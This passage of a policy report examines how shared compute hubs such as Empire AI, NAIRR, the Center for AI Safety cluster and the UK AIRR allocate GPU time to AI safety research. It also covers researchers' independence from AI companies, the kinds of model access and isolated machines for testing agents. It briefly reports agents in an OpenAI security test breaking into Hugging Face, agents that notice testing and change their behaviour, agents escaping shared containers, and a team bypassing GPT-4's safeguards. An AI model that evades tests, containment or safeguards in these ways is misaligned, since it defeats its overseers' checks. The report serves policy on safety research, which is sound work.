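Empire AI measures computing time in service units. An hour on an Alpha GPU uses one unit and an hour on a Beta GPU uses two, according to *Service units and allocations for Alpha+Beta* (Harrison, 2025). Priority in the queue doubles the units charged. A request for 1,000 GPU-hours on Alpha without priority therefore uses 1,000 units. At Columbia, this would cost the researcher $250, because the university pays half of the 50-cent price per unit. Based on Harrison's estimate of Amazon's prices, renting the same GPU-hours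 there would cost about $4,000.

Beta should be cheaper still, despite its higher hourly price. A job costs less on Beta if it runs more than twice as fast there as on Alpha, and Empire AI's figures imply larger speedups than that. But Beta accepts only jobs that use at least four GPUs, so small experiments may have to run on Alpha.

Columbia reviews the proposal and can initially award up to 2,000 units, enough to run this test and repeat it once. The group can ask for more during the year. After approval, the researchers get accounts and learn to use the system. The Rochester Institute of Technology, another member institution, requires an introductory session. The researchers then submit their job to a queue, and it starts when eight GPUs are free and no higher-priority job can use them.

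Harrison's *Terms and conditions of use of Empire AI resources* requires research groups to submit a short report and a one-slide summary a month after their allocation ends. A group that doesn't submit them can't get another allocation. A group that runs out of units early can still use a free queue, where other users' jobs may interrupt its own. Empire AI removes a group's accounts and any remaining data after the group has gone three months without a new allocation.

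When the University at Buffalo invited proposals in autumn 2025, researchers who already used Alpha had to submit a new proposal to keep their access.

### Five ways to divide a machine

Most hubs combine several of the following rules.

| Rule | How it works | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | Each member institution gets a set part of the machine and divides it among its researchers | Members, especially those with few users |
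| Peer review | Other researchers judge the proposals | Established groups with time to write |
| Small awards on demand | Staff approve requests up to a limit | Newcomers and short tests |
| Time reserved for a theme | Only projects on a chosen subject qualify | Researchers whose work fits the organisers' definition |
| Director's discretion | One person can approve exceptions | Urgent or unusual projects, and people who know the director |

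AI Forge reserves computing time for a theme and has a council make the selections, while NSF's new programme lets each state hub choose its own rule for allocating time.

### Empire AI: equal shares for unequal members

Empire AI gives each member institution the same amount of computing time. In August 2025, Harrison expected its Alpha and Beta systems to deliver about 6.3 million service units a year, or 700,000 per institution. That total covers nine institutions, but Empire AI now has ten members. Columbia still lists its share as 700,000. Alpha has grown from 104 to 192 GPUs. The extra 88 GPUs could supply about 770,000 units a year, enough for a tenth share if the 2025 total did not already include them.

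Harrison assumed that each institution would support 35 projects and give each project about 20,000 units, which equals 2.3 Alpha GPUs running all year. Columbia's first awards are a tenth of this size, so its share could cover 350 of them.

SUNY gets one share for its 64 campuses. If its four main research campuses split it evenly, Binghamton would have 175,000 units a year, enough for about nine average projects. Harrison's rules do not mention a separate share for the Binghamton safety centre. The centre's scientists work at many institutions, so they would presumably apply through their own universities, each with its own forms and deadlines.

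Each institution also chooses its own projects. At Buffalo, a committee reviews proposals after an annual call. Faculty who miss the call can ask for any units still available, and the university's research office passes suitable requests to Empire AI. The University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Cluster Information* reports "many more proposals than the system can support" in the 2025–26 round, but gives no ratio. Neither Buffalo's guide nor Columbia's lists the criteria reviewers use to judge proposals.

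Empire AI began enforcing the limits on 1 October 2026, and Buffalo's current awards end in June 2027, so a project that received units but has barely started may have to hurry.

### NAIRR: several tracks for American institutions

The NAIRR Pilot is open to researchers and educators at American institutions. Microsoft, one of its partners, lists universities, non-profits, government agencies, and small companies with federal grants as eligible. Awards can be computing time, cloud credits or API credits, according to San Diego State University. API credits matter for evaluation because researchers can use them to test models whose weights are private.

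Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) describes the main tracks:

- Full-scale research requests need a three-page proposal.
- Start-Up requests need only a short description. The amounts are capped, and NAIRR makes the award within two weeks.
- Classroom requests are for teaching.
- Deep Partnerships involve close collaboration.

NAIRR added Sandbox projects in January 2026. They give "anyone interested in exploring" AI an isolated environment for experiments, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities*. A safety researcher could use one to learn the tools or check that code works before writing a full proposal.

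According to Granted AI, a website that lists grants, NAIRR's research awards last 12 months. It says NAIRR reviews applications monthly, accepts them until it has committed all its resources, and requires results to be open and publishable. Requests had no fixed upper limit in 2024, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A project that needs more time must send a progress report, and the organisation that owns the machine decides whether to grant it.

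The first call emphasized safety research, including testing, interpretability, protection against adversarial attacks, ways to make models obey "safety guarantees", and work on bias and privacy. The NAIRR Pilot said it could consider other projects only "secondarily". A later list of focus areas, on the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page, includes environmental and climate problems. Safety projects therefore had an advantage in 2024, but projects in other fields may since have gained it too.

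### The Center for AI Safety: few limits after entry

The Center for AI Safety's cluster is hard to get access to, but approved projects can use it with no cap on the number of GPUs or GPU-hours. The lead researcher can add four collaborators without asking, and more if the staff agree. Trainees and other early-career researchers typically get access only to certain nodes.

The staff review projects three times a year, around early February, June and October. Researchers can ask for access until the next review or the one after it, which gives them up to eight months. At each review they must report their progress. To extend a project, they need a strong proposal, and the staff also consider what the team has already produced on the cluster. This favours groups with a record of publications over groups whose first experiment failed for good reasons.

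The cluster still limits individual jobs. It stops a job after 48 hours unless the staff have agreed to a longer one, so the 125-hour test would have to run as three jobs. Its scheduler also gives lower priority to jobs that use many GPUs. The staff can raise a job's priority case by case, but they do not publish their criteria for doing so or the waiting time for new applications.

### The UK: government priorities and a lottery

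The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of public supercomputers. Its two current machines are Isambard-AI at Bristol, which has 5,448 GPUs, and Zenith at Cambridge. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, handles applications to use them.

The easiest way to get computing time is the Gateway route, which UKRI describes in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. A successful project gets up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, or about 4.6 GPUs running continuously. Its researchers can ask once for another 50% if they have used more than 90% of the award and have time left. The Columbia group's test would take a tenth of a Gateway award.

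One member of staff reviews each application against three criteria: whether the project fits AIRR and uses AI in a new way, what it will produce and who will benefit, and how it supports government priorities. Staff place applications in three tiers, and those in the top tier get time first. People who have never used AIRR have priority. If time is short, a lottery decides between applications in the same tier. UKRI makes awards every two weeks and expects researchers to get access about a month after they apply. It does not carry unsuccessful applications over to the next round.

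A lottery makes sense when reviewers can't reliably rank good projects. But a good project can then lose the draw and not get computing time when it would be most useful.

For larger projects, UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project on Isambard-AI, over 6 or 12 months. The largest award would run 160 GPUs continuously for a year. The call offered 8 million GPU-hours in total, about a sixth of what the machine can supply in a year. It could support 160 of the smallest projects or five of the largest.

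Applicants to this call each reviewed up to five other proposals, and UKRI rejected the application of anyone who did not finish their reviews on time. UKRI divided applicants into pools so that nobody's scores could affect the ranking of their own application. The criteria included ambition, previous experience with GPUs, and evidence that the research depended on more computing.

Small and medium-sized British companies can get 20,000 GPU-hours through the UKRI Rapid Access route. An earlier route for projects of 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours required applicants to use a Gateway award first or spend the first month proving that their plans would work.

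It is unclear how far demand exceeds supply. University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports that every call for access to Isambard-AI was oversubscribed. But Salmon's *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (2026) reports that a government-commissioned evaluation found AIRR's early capacity was enough for its users and has only recently begun to look tight. Both could be true, since a call can offer less computing time than applicants want while the machine still has spare capacity. Neither source gives a ratio of demand to supply.

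Salmon also cites a consultancy's estimate that British users need 33–40 billion GPU-hours a year and that national facilities meet about 15% of this need. That share would be at least 5 billion hours, but Isambard-AI can supply only about 48 million a year. The estimate either contains an error or counts something other than hours on machines like Isambard-AI, so it can't be used to judge an applicant's chances.

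| | Empire AI | NAIRR Pilot | Center for AI Safety | UK AIRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may lead a project | Faculty and staff of members | Researchers at US institutions | New outside applicants with a Schmidt Sciences grant (September 2025) | Researchers at UK organisations |
| Size of award | About 20,000 units on average, as planned | Start-Up capped; no fixed limit on others in 2024 | No cap | 10,000 GPU-hours, or up to 1.4 million in the 2026 call |
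| What counts | Each member decides | Fit with focus areas | Safety research that does not advance capabilities | Novelty, expected results, government priorities |
| Wait for an award | Not stated; annual call at Buffalo | Two weeks for Start-Up | Not stated | About a month for Gateway |
| Demand and supply | Far more proposals than capacity at Buffalo | No ratio readily available | Limited capacity; no ratio | Calls oversubscribed; no ratio |

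### How a scheduler divides a busy machine

An award gives a project the right to submit jobs, but a program called a scheduler determines when they run. Empire AI, the Center for AI Safety and many universities use a scheduler called Slurm, which gives each waiting job a priority. The operators of COSMA, a British research supercomputer, explain that priority can depend on how much computing the user has already had, how long the job has waited and how large it is. A high-priority job may still have to wait until enough GPUs are free.

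The most important factor is often fair share, which lowers the priority of groups that have recently used a lot. Slurm's classic formula is:

F = 2^(−U/S)

Here S is the share of the machine to which a group is entitled, and U is its share of recent use. F is 1 for a group that has used nothing and falls towards 0 as its use grows. A group entitled to 10% gets these values:

| Share of recent use (U) | F | Priority points at a weight of 50,000 |
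|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 50,000 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 35,400 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 25,000 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 12,500 |

The last column uses the weight that Arias's *The Empire AI Alpha Fairshare and Performance Model* gives for Alpha. A job can gain at most 10,000 points for its age and 5,000 for its size. The gap between a group at 5% and one at 20% is about 22,900 points, so the heavier user can't overtake the lighter one by waiting or submitting a job of a different size. But past use counts for less over time. If it counts half as much after each week, a group that stops running jobs at 20% falls to about 10% after one week and 5% after two.

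These numbers are only illustrative, because Arias gives the weights but not Alpha's formula. Newer versions of Slurm normally rank groups by their use relative to their share instead. In an example from NC State University's *How Job Priority Works*, a project that has slightly exceeded its share has a factor of 0.87, whereas the classic formula would give about 0.47.

Alpha also limits each institution to 96 of the 192 GPUs at once, and each person to up to 30 running jobs and 200 in the system. The scheduler fits small jobs into gaps that a large job can't use, so a small evaluation may start early even on a busy day.

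Fair share replaced a simpler method at Empire AI. According to Harrison, in *Institutional allocations and job scheduling/preemption*, until September 2025 one institution had priority each week on some of Alpha's nodes, and its jobs could interrupt others there. With six institutions taking turns, a group that needed many GPUs the day after its priority week ended had to wait five weeks for the next one. Fair share suits irregular work better because a group that has used little computing time recently can move ahead of heavy users at any time. However, if the scheduler counts use by institution, a safety group that has run few jobs may lose priority because its colleagues have run many.

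### Researchers without a member institution

Everyone on an Empire AI project must belong to a member institution and live in the United States, unless the Executive Director approves an exception. Harrison's terms give no criteria for exceptions and no deadline for deciding on them. Buffalo tells its researchers that external collaborators can't have access. An independent researcher in New York would therefore need a post at a member institution, an exception, or a partner who runs the experiments for them.

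Other hubs let members bring in outsiders. AccelerateAI, a Welsh university cluster, admits its partners' external collaborators, according to SHAREing's *AccelerateAI*. An outsider has to know a member to get access, but can at least use the machine directly.

Outsiders may also lose access when money runs short. Bede, a computer shared by universities in northern England, had an allocation for external users until its funding ran out in July 2026. Six of the eight universities then agreed to pay for another year and dropped that allocation. This raised Manchester's share from an eighth to a sixth, according to the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026). External users lost access even though some of the older GPUs were still underused.

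An American non-profit that studies AI safety can apply to NAIRR directly. An independent researcher with no institution apparently can't get an ordinary research award, though a Sandbox project may be possible. ACCESS, the NSF programme for national computers, could be more promising. In most cases, the ACCESS Allocations Policies require only that a project leader be a researcher or educator based in the United States, at graduate level or above. ACCESS accepts work from any field and reviews larger requests more closely.

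Companies of any size can lead AIRR projects under the rules in UKRI (2025), as can British charities and non-profits. The project leader needs a contract with the organisation, so an independent researcher might have to set up a company. However, only research organisations can do fundamental research, and a small company must meet part of the cost of other work. In a feasibility study, computing can make up at most 70% of the eligible costs, so a small company or a non-profit outside academia must spend at least £3 of its own money for every £7 of free computing.

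Foreign universities have the fewest options. They can't lead NAIRR or AIRR projects, although UKRI's checks on international partnerships suggest that their researchers could join a British team. The Center for AI Safety is the exception among the four, since it has accepted professors at foreign universities. Before it limited new outside users to Schmidt Sciences grantees, anyone could apply, but places were mainly for professors, according to its application form.

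### Are general rules a disadvantage for safety projects?

Some safety research needs computing at short notice. The best time to look for serious faults in an open-weight model is the first few weeks after its release, before many people build products on it. How soon outside researchers can start testing depends mainly on whether they already have a computing allocation.

A group with unused units at Empire AI can begin as soon as its job reaches the front of the queue, provided its approved project covers the new model. A new applicant to NAIRR's Start-Up track could have an award in two weeks, and one to the UK's Gateway route in about a month. At Buffalo, a group without an allocation could get units only if some were spare; otherwise it would have to wait for the next annual call. The large British call closed on 17 July 2026, too early for groups wanting to study a model released after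 that date. Its earliest projects started on 24 August, so even someone who applied on the last day waited more than five weeks.

Isambard's operators do not offer researchers general access for development and testing, because the machine's funders do not allow it.

Researchers can avoid some of this delay by applying before they know which model they will test. A proposal could describe the method and ask for enough computing time to test, say, four new models over the year. Reviewers may find such a proposal harder to judge than one for a fixed experiment, but it suits an annual allocation well. It would work less well for a Gateway award, which expires after three months.

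The criteria can also cause problems for safety researchers. Gateway applicants must explain what is new about their use of AI, but a useful safety test may repeat an old method on a new model. The 2026 call gave priority to medicine, fusion, materials and similar fields. A safety project could qualify under "AI for scientific discovery", which included new algorithms and software tools, but it would have to fit a description written for other kinds of work. Computing needs are also difficult to estimate, because a test that finds something alarming needs many more runs than one that finds nothing, and a 50% top-up may not cover them.

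The Gateway route's suggested topics include resistance to adversarial attacks and clear explanations of a model's decisions, and NAIRR's first call favoured safety outright. Researchers who study a new virus or a sudden flood also need computing quickly, so the timing problem isn't unique to AI safety. None of the four systems seems to publish success rates by field, so it is unclear whether safety proposals fail more often than others.

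The written rules of general hubs do not exclude safety research, and small requests get fairly light review. But the rules favour planned, novel projects from people who already belong to an eligible institution. This puts independent tests of newly released models at a disadvantage, because they are often unplanned, not novel and run by people outside those institutions.

A hub could fix much of this by keeping a small reserve for urgent tests. One per cent of an Empire AI member's annual share is 7,000 units, enough for seven tests like the Columbia group's. UKRI can already go further by pausing the large projects from its 2026 call to make room for urgent national needs. Officials could use that power to test a dangerous model quickly, but they could also use it to interrupt a safety project for something else. Outside researchers could rely more easily on a reserve with published conditions,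 as long as the hub also settled the security limits on dangerous tests in advance.

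## Independence from AI companies and access to their models

A researcher with a large computing allocation may still depend on an AI company for money, a topic, permission to publish or the model itself. In EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*, Governor Hochul describes New York's Binghamton safety centre as "an independent arm of research", but "independent" could refer to any of these four things or to others.

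### Four kinds of independence

- Funding: who pays for the staff, machines and buildings?
- Questions: who chooses what to study?
- Publication: who can delay, change or stop the release of results?
- Model access: who decides whether researchers can use a model, in what form and for how long?

A research group can have access to models, independent funding, control over its research questions or freedom to publish without having the others. A company's own safety team usually has the best access to models, but the company pays its salaries and can stop it from publishing. A university group with public money can choose its questions and publish freely, but it loses access to a closed model if the company blocks its account. Freedom to publish probably matters most, because readers can allow for a known funder or a narrow question but not for results they never see.

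A conflict of interest arises when someone's duty in one role is at odds with an interest they have in another. It describes a person's position and does not imply that they have behaved badly. Public money can create such conflicts too. Hell Gate's *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026) describes the state's conflict in its title. New York wants AI startups and jobs, but it also wants tests that could embarrass AI companies.

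| | Funding | Questions | Publication | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binghamton centre | Private donors and the state | The centre, plus requests from the state | No detailed rule announced | Developers, except for open-weight models |
| AI Forge | Federal agencies | Agencies and companies set the topics, universities propose projects | Open release preferred, but contracts may restrict it | Probably companies, through the programme |
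| NVIDIA's pledge | NVIDIA | Agent safety and security; who selects projects is unclear | Unclear | Developers, except for open-weight models |

### The Binghamton centre and its lead donor

Tom Secunda, the centre's lead donor, chairs Empire AI's board, and Jeannette Wing, an interim director of the centre, is a member. Both therefore have a reason to favour the centre when GPUs are scarce. The centre's researchers might also hesitate to criticise Empire AI, for example over weak security. Secunda could influence their choice of topics without giving instructions, because the directors will presumably want another gift when the first runs out.

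However, neither of Secunda's roles ties the centre to a frontier developer. He co-founded Bloomberg, which sells financial data, and in 2024 EIN Presswire named two private funders of Empire AI, Secunda and the Simons Foundation. The governor's office calls him the board's "independent Chair", which presumably means he represents none of the member institutions. Most of the centre's scientists keep their university posts, so their livelihoods do not depend on his gift. Each member institution also divides its own computing time, so the board should rarely have to vote on the centre's requests. If Empire AI considered creating a separate share for the centre, Secunda and Wing could leave the decision to the other board members.

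Secunda argues that AI will bring its full benefits only if people trust it, and that independent tests are the way to earn that trust. This stated aim gives him a reason not to interfere with the results, even if a sceptic might worry that he wants research that reassures the public, because people would soon stop believing tests that always reassured them.

Money from companies could become a larger problem. Binghamton University expects the centre to work with industry on projects that fit its mission, which leaves open whether companies may pay for them or read the results before publication. The centre could settle this with two public rules. It could refuse a developer's money for tests of that developer's models, and let no company block or delay publication, except for a short, fixed period when the results reveal flaws that attackers could exploit.

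### AI Forge: public money, company topics

The government funds AI Forge, but companies take part in much of the rest of the programme. Eight frontier companies helped to agree its 15 research challenges. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, says that company representatives who join the programme's forum may read the universities' responses. Forum participants are also to share the intellectual property that the projects produce. DARPA promises university teams frontier-scale compute and models without naming the suppliers, but the models will almost certainly have to come from the companies.

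Companies could use this position to keep awkward questions off the list. The challenges cover ways to explain, contain and defend AI systems, but not whether developers keep their published safety promises. The universities' responses also name key faculty members, which could help companies recruit them.

DARPA defends the arrangement by arguing that companies neglect these challenges because they have no immediate commercial payoff. It wants universities to take the early risk and develop the work until companies find it worth investing in. This requires companies to say where their systems fail and what they could use. A government council selects the projects, and DARPA prefers open release of the results. Research on tracing an agent's failures without access to the model's internals, one of the challenges, could even make researchers less dependent on companies, because outsiders could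 apply these methods to a closed model.

The government may restrict publication more than the companies do. DARPA describes the work as fundamental research, which American universities can normally publish. But it also asked universities whether they can handle controlled or classified information, and it gave publication restrictions as an example of contract terms that might delay an agreement. A team that found a serious fault in a model the military uses might therefore face government pressure to keep it secret, even if the developer didn't object to publication.

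### NVIDIA's gift of its own products

NVIDIA's pledge to British researchers brings business to the cloud companies in its partner network and gets more researchers used to its software. Researchers who rely on the gift may avoid work that reflects badly on the company, such as a study of security flaws in that software. NVIDIA also sells chips to AI developers, so it has an interest in their success.

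The argument for accepting computing grants from NVIDIA is that it depends less on any one model than a developer does. A grant does not have to give NVIDIA any say over results, and researchers can run open-weight models from many developers on its GPUs. Some unwelcome findings would not hurt its business. For example, if researchers showed that every agent needs a second model to monitor it, customers would need more chips.

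The research's independence will depend heavily on who allocates the computing time. If a British public body allocated it under published rules, NVIDIA would control how much time researchers get but not what they do with it.

### What each kind of model access permits

A group that passes the first three tests of independence can still fail the fourth. The usual forms of access are:

| Access | What researchers can do | Safety research it permits |
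|---|---|---|
| Public API | Send inputs and read outputs | Evaluation, attacks through the input, AI control experiments with an agent in the researchers' own sandbox |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Also retrain the model on their own examples | Tests with poisoned fine-tuning data, and control experiments on a model trained to misbehave |
| Downloadable weights | Run, inspect and change the model on their own machines | All of the above, plus interpretability based on activations |
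| Access before release | Whatever the developer agrees to | Usually evaluation and attacks, early enough to affect the release |

Access before release may be no deeper than other forms of access. A tester may get only an API, a few weeks before the public does. Early access is still valuable because the developer can fix a fault or delay the release before anyone relies on the model. With any API, however, the company can see the test inputs, screen the training examples, or change the model between runs, so another group may be unable to repeat the experiment.

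Even downloadable weights do not allow every kind of research. Developers often keep their training data private, and researchers who study how poisoned data affects a model's original training have to train a model themselves. DARPA includes original training in its challenge on compromised data. University groups can study it on small models, but they then have to show that the results hold for large ones.

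Owning GPUs helps mainly with models whose weights researchers can run locally. The earlier test of a 70-billion-parameter model took 3,000 runs and 1,000 GPU-hours on Empire AI. If the Columbia group ran the same test on a closed model, the company's computers would do nearly all the work. Suppose each run used 200,000 tokens and the company charged $5 per million. The bill would be:

3,000 × 0.2 million tokens × $5 per million = $3,000

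The group would need API credits or cash, and its allocation on Empire AI would not reduce the bill.

There are two partial exceptions. In an AI control experiment, researchers can run an open-weight model on their own GPUs to monitor a closed agent. Researchers can also develop attacks on open-weight models, then test those attacks on closed ones. The team that used the Center for AI Safety's cluster to help bypass GPT-4's safeguards took this second approach.

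Even the largest public computer cannot run a model whose developer keeps the weights private. Empire AI's Alpha and Beta together have 480 GPUs, while Britain's publicly funded Isambard-AI has 5,448. Hochul was therefore wrong when, according to Hell Gate, she promised the Binghamton centre's scientists "the highest computing power anywhere outside the private sector" at its launch.

### How far open-weight models trail

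How much this matters depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gave Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its Intelligence Index in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (2026). Xiaomi claims a score of 46.3 on the same index for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). By these scores, the best open-weight model was about 12 points behind in late September 2026.

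This measure is rough because the index covers general ability, not safety, and a difference in points does not convert directly into months. The gap also changes quickly, since the leading closed models had only 53 points on 7 September.

The lag between open-weight and closed models does less harm to research on methods than to tests of particular models. A technique for finding hidden goals in a model's activations may well work on a more capable model, though somebody with access to that model has to check. A finding that an open-weight model can't carry out a complicated cyberattack is only weak evidence that a stronger closed model can't.

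Xiaomi's nearest open-weight rivals in that comparison, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, also come from Chinese companies, while several of the leading closed models come from American ones. New York's regulators will therefore probably hear most about models that the Binghamton centre cannot examine as thoroughly.

### What New York's RAISE Act will disclose

Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. From 1 January 2027, it creates these duties:

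- Large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks. They must also register by that date through a portal that the state office DIGIT is opening.
- Frontier developers that the law covers must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

The frameworks should be specific rather than just state principles. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that negotiators changed the text to require developers to explain in detail the measures they will take and how they will "handle" risks, instead of how they will "approach" them. The legislature's version went further on incident reporting and would have required companies to report threats they believed to be imminent. DIGIT can write its own rules, and companies that break the law could face civil penalties, according to News 12 Westchester.

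Accounts differ on how much of this the Binghamton centre will examine. Hell Gate expects the centre's researchers to assess the frameworks. Politico, as quoted in Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026), reports only that Hochul's office hopes they will. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* says the centre will work with DIGIT at the state's request, so it will probably review the frameworks only if DIGIT asks.

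Reviewing a developer's safety framework does not give a centre access to the model. Suppose a developer promises to test each new model for dangerous hacking skills and to hold it back if it scores above a certain level. The centre can't repeat that test before release. After release it can use the public API, but the public version may refuse hacking tasks that the developer tested with the safeguards switched off. A low score would then show that the safeguards work, but not whether the developer measured the underlying skill correctly.

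Engadget also concludes that the law will not solve the problem of unreleased models. To test them, the centre would need a developer's consent or a new legal power. Neither the centre nor any developer appears to have announced an access agreement by the November launch. An agreement would have to cover which version the centre gets, how long before release, and what it may publish. Hochul plans to propose more AI safety laws within weeks, which could include access for testing, though she has not said so.

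### Machines that an agent cannot leave

Researchers who get access to a model may also need a safe place to run it. An agent that can run code may try to use any file, password or network connection it finds, and in a test of its hacking skills, researchers have asked it to do so. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hell Gate cites this as an example of what the Binghamton centre wants to prevent.

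Academic clusters make sharing easy, so they are often poor places for such tests. Users typically share storage and login computers, and their jobs may have internet access for downloading software. Jobs are usually packaged in containers, which separate programs but normally leave them on the same operating system. An agent that found a flaw in that operating system might reach other people's work.

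A safer arrangement uses separate machines and storage, with no real passwords on them. The researchers keep their records where the agent can't alter them and can cut the power from outside. An open-weight model can run there without an internet connection. A closed model needs at least a connection to the company's API, and the researchers must stop the agent from using it for anything else.

Isolation can also make a test less realistic. DARPA warns that capable agents can learn that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so researchers may have to build convincing copies of websites and other services. Tests of many agents at once need a whole isolated network. Wing has such tests in mind, since Slashdot quotes her on detecting and preventing harm from swarms of autonomous agents.

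According to EIN Presswire's *Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station selects Dell Technologies*, the zero-trust controls at Texas A&M's IGNITE hub are meant to let projects with different security requirements share computers, so that the university does not need a separate system for each.

An agent is harder to restrict in this way because it often runs with the permissions of the researcher who started it. A system that checks only those permissions would let the agent read or delete whatever the researcher could. IGNITE's managers could give each agent a separate account with far fewer permissions, but Dell does not describe this in its announcement. DARPA also uses the term "zero trust" for its sandbox challenge, meaning that the sandbox must contain the agent even if the agent is untrustworthy.

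Universities that already do classified research may have isolated machines, which could give a safety group a secure place to work. But these universities' rules can exclude foreign students and restrict publication, so the group could lose some of its independence.

A general hub could instead set aside a few of its own machines. Reserving one eight-GPU node on Alpha all year would take up 70,080 GPU-hours, about a tenth of what each member institution gets. Empire AI could recover some of those hours by returning the node to the shared pool between tests, if its staff erased it completely each time.

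## Whether shared computing changes the research done

A hub can give researchers plenty of time on good machines and still change little about their research, because some of them would have done the same work on other computers. Additionality is the research they would not have done, or would have done differently, without the hub. Evaluators cannot observe it directly, so they must estimate what a team would have done without the hub's GPUs, usually from similar teams that did not have access to them.

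### Four effects that a project count hides

Additionality covers four effects, and a hub can have any of them without the others.

| Effect | Example |
|---|---|
| More research | A group tests ten open-weight models instead of two |
| Different topics | A group that worked on image recognition takes up interpretability |
| Different people | A lecturer at a small college runs a large experiment for the first time |
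| Better results | A team repeats a test 3,000 times instead of 300 and catches a rare failure |

Which effect matters depends on the hub's purpose. If a group switches from image recognition to interpretability, safety research gains a project but the total amount of research stays the same. That would be a success for a state that wants more safety research, but not necessarily for a hub meant to support all of science. A hub could also bring in hundreds of new users from medicine without changing safety research.

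The number of projects a hub serves does not measure whether shared computing changes the research done. It counts a group that would otherwise have rented the same GPUs the same as one that would have given up. The number also depends on how the hub divides its computing time. With a million GPU-hours, it can support 100 projects of 10,000 hours each or 1,000 projects of 1,000 hours each.

### What NAIRR reports about itself

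NAIRR, the federal programme that shares out computing from agencies and companies, held its first annual meeting in February 2025, and the NAIRR Pilot (2025) published a final report on it that April. OpenMined, a NAIRR partner that supplies privacy software, relays the main figures in *One Year In*: more than 250 research projects in 40 states, 22 classroom awards and 20 infrastructure projects. A year later, NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, which introduces the programme's two-year progress update, reported over 600 research teams and 6,000 students across every state, the capital and Puerto Rico. NAIRR clearly grew, but it is hard to say by how much because the units changed from projects to teams and from classes to students.

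By the time of the first meeting, researchers had requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours, enough to keep about 11,400 GPUs running for a year. OpenMined calls this a sign of "massive unmet need", but later in the same article uses the same number to suggest that compute is available and that access to data is the real obstacle. The number alone supports neither reading, because it shows how much computing people requested when it was free and does not show what they did if they were refused.

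Researchers at R1 universities, the top research tier, made 69% of the requests to NAIRR in its first year, those at other universities 22%, and non-profits 5%. The R1 share is close to the 71% that Allen and Taufer give for users of national computing resources, so NAIRR seems to have drawn on much the same institutions as the older programmes. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a share of requests and the second a share of users. NAIRR may also have reached new people within the R1 universities.

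NSF says that for many teams, access enabled research "that would otherwise have been difficult or impossible to conduct". The article gives no number for "many" and no comparison with teams that went without access. Research that would have been impossible without access is wholly additional, but teams might have done the research that was only difficult anyway, a few months later or on a smaller scale.

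Two of the five projects that NSF describes are safety research. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code, and identified a new security risk. The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University is meant to let researchers across the country examine the internal computations of large language models. The second project plausibly would not exist without shared computing, since few universities could offer such a service alone. But it uses both NAIRR resources and DeltaAI, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, so it is hard to say how much it depends on any one programme.

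Counting projects can also understate a hub's effect. The Fabric is one project, but if it works, many groups that never applied to NAIRR will use it. David Bau of Northeastern similarly argued in his keynote at the 2025 meeting that NAIRR should support a research ecosystem and not be "a shopping bag for GPUs".

### How many NAIRR projects concern safety

Neither NSF nor the NAIRR Pilot appears to have published the number or share of projects on safety, security or trustworthiness. Neither figure can be inferred from the theme of the first call, which favoured safety. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reports that the 35 winners ranged from research on language-model safety to models for aquatic sciences and the detection of farm pests.

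NAIRR's own categories do not help much to identify safety research either. The March 2026 schedule on Internet2's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Annual Meeting* page has a track of short talks called "Engineering, Safety, and Trustworthy AI", which could include talks about engineering alone.

The NAIRR Pilot promised to post the lead researcher, institution, title and abstract of every supported project, so outsiders could count how many are safety research. No such count seems to exist, so their share of all projects is unknown. A sensible rule would include a project if its abstract presents safety research, as defined at the start, as the main purpose. It would exclude projects that use AI to protect something else, such as a power grid, and projects that only make a model more accurate. Two people should apply the rule separately and publish how often they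 disagreed.

The safety share would still depend on how borderline cases are classified. Another of NSF's five examples, Cornell's KnotGym, is a simulated environment in which AI models try to tie and untie knots. It tests what models can do, which is evaluation in a broad sense, but its purpose is to guide robotics. Counting it as safety research raises the safety share of the five from 40% to 60%. NSF picked these projects to illustrate NAIRR's benefits, so neither figure is an estimate for the whole programme.

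NSF may already have better data. NSF (2025) planned to evaluate the pilot in the 2026 fiscal year, if it had the resources, and listed "project mapping data" among its sources. It would examine one of three topics: safe, secure and trustworthy AI; human health; or environment and infrastructure. It would ask either what lessons the pilot offered for a full programme or what early outcomes or breakthroughs the pilot had produced. It proposed interviews, a document review and descriptive analysis. Neither question requires a comparison with research done without NAIRR.

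NSF does not appear to have published a result, and the three activities in its *FY 2027 Annual Evidence Plan* do not include an evaluation of NAIRR. One activity is a general framework for measuring the impact of NSF's investments, especially on economic growth. NSF will try out measures such as jobs, patents and new knowledge. Safety research could score poorly on jobs and patents, since a company's decision to delay a faulty model because of a safety test creates neither.

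### Three studies of computing and publications

Without an evaluation of a hub, the nearest evidence comes from studies that compare computing with publications across thousands of papers.

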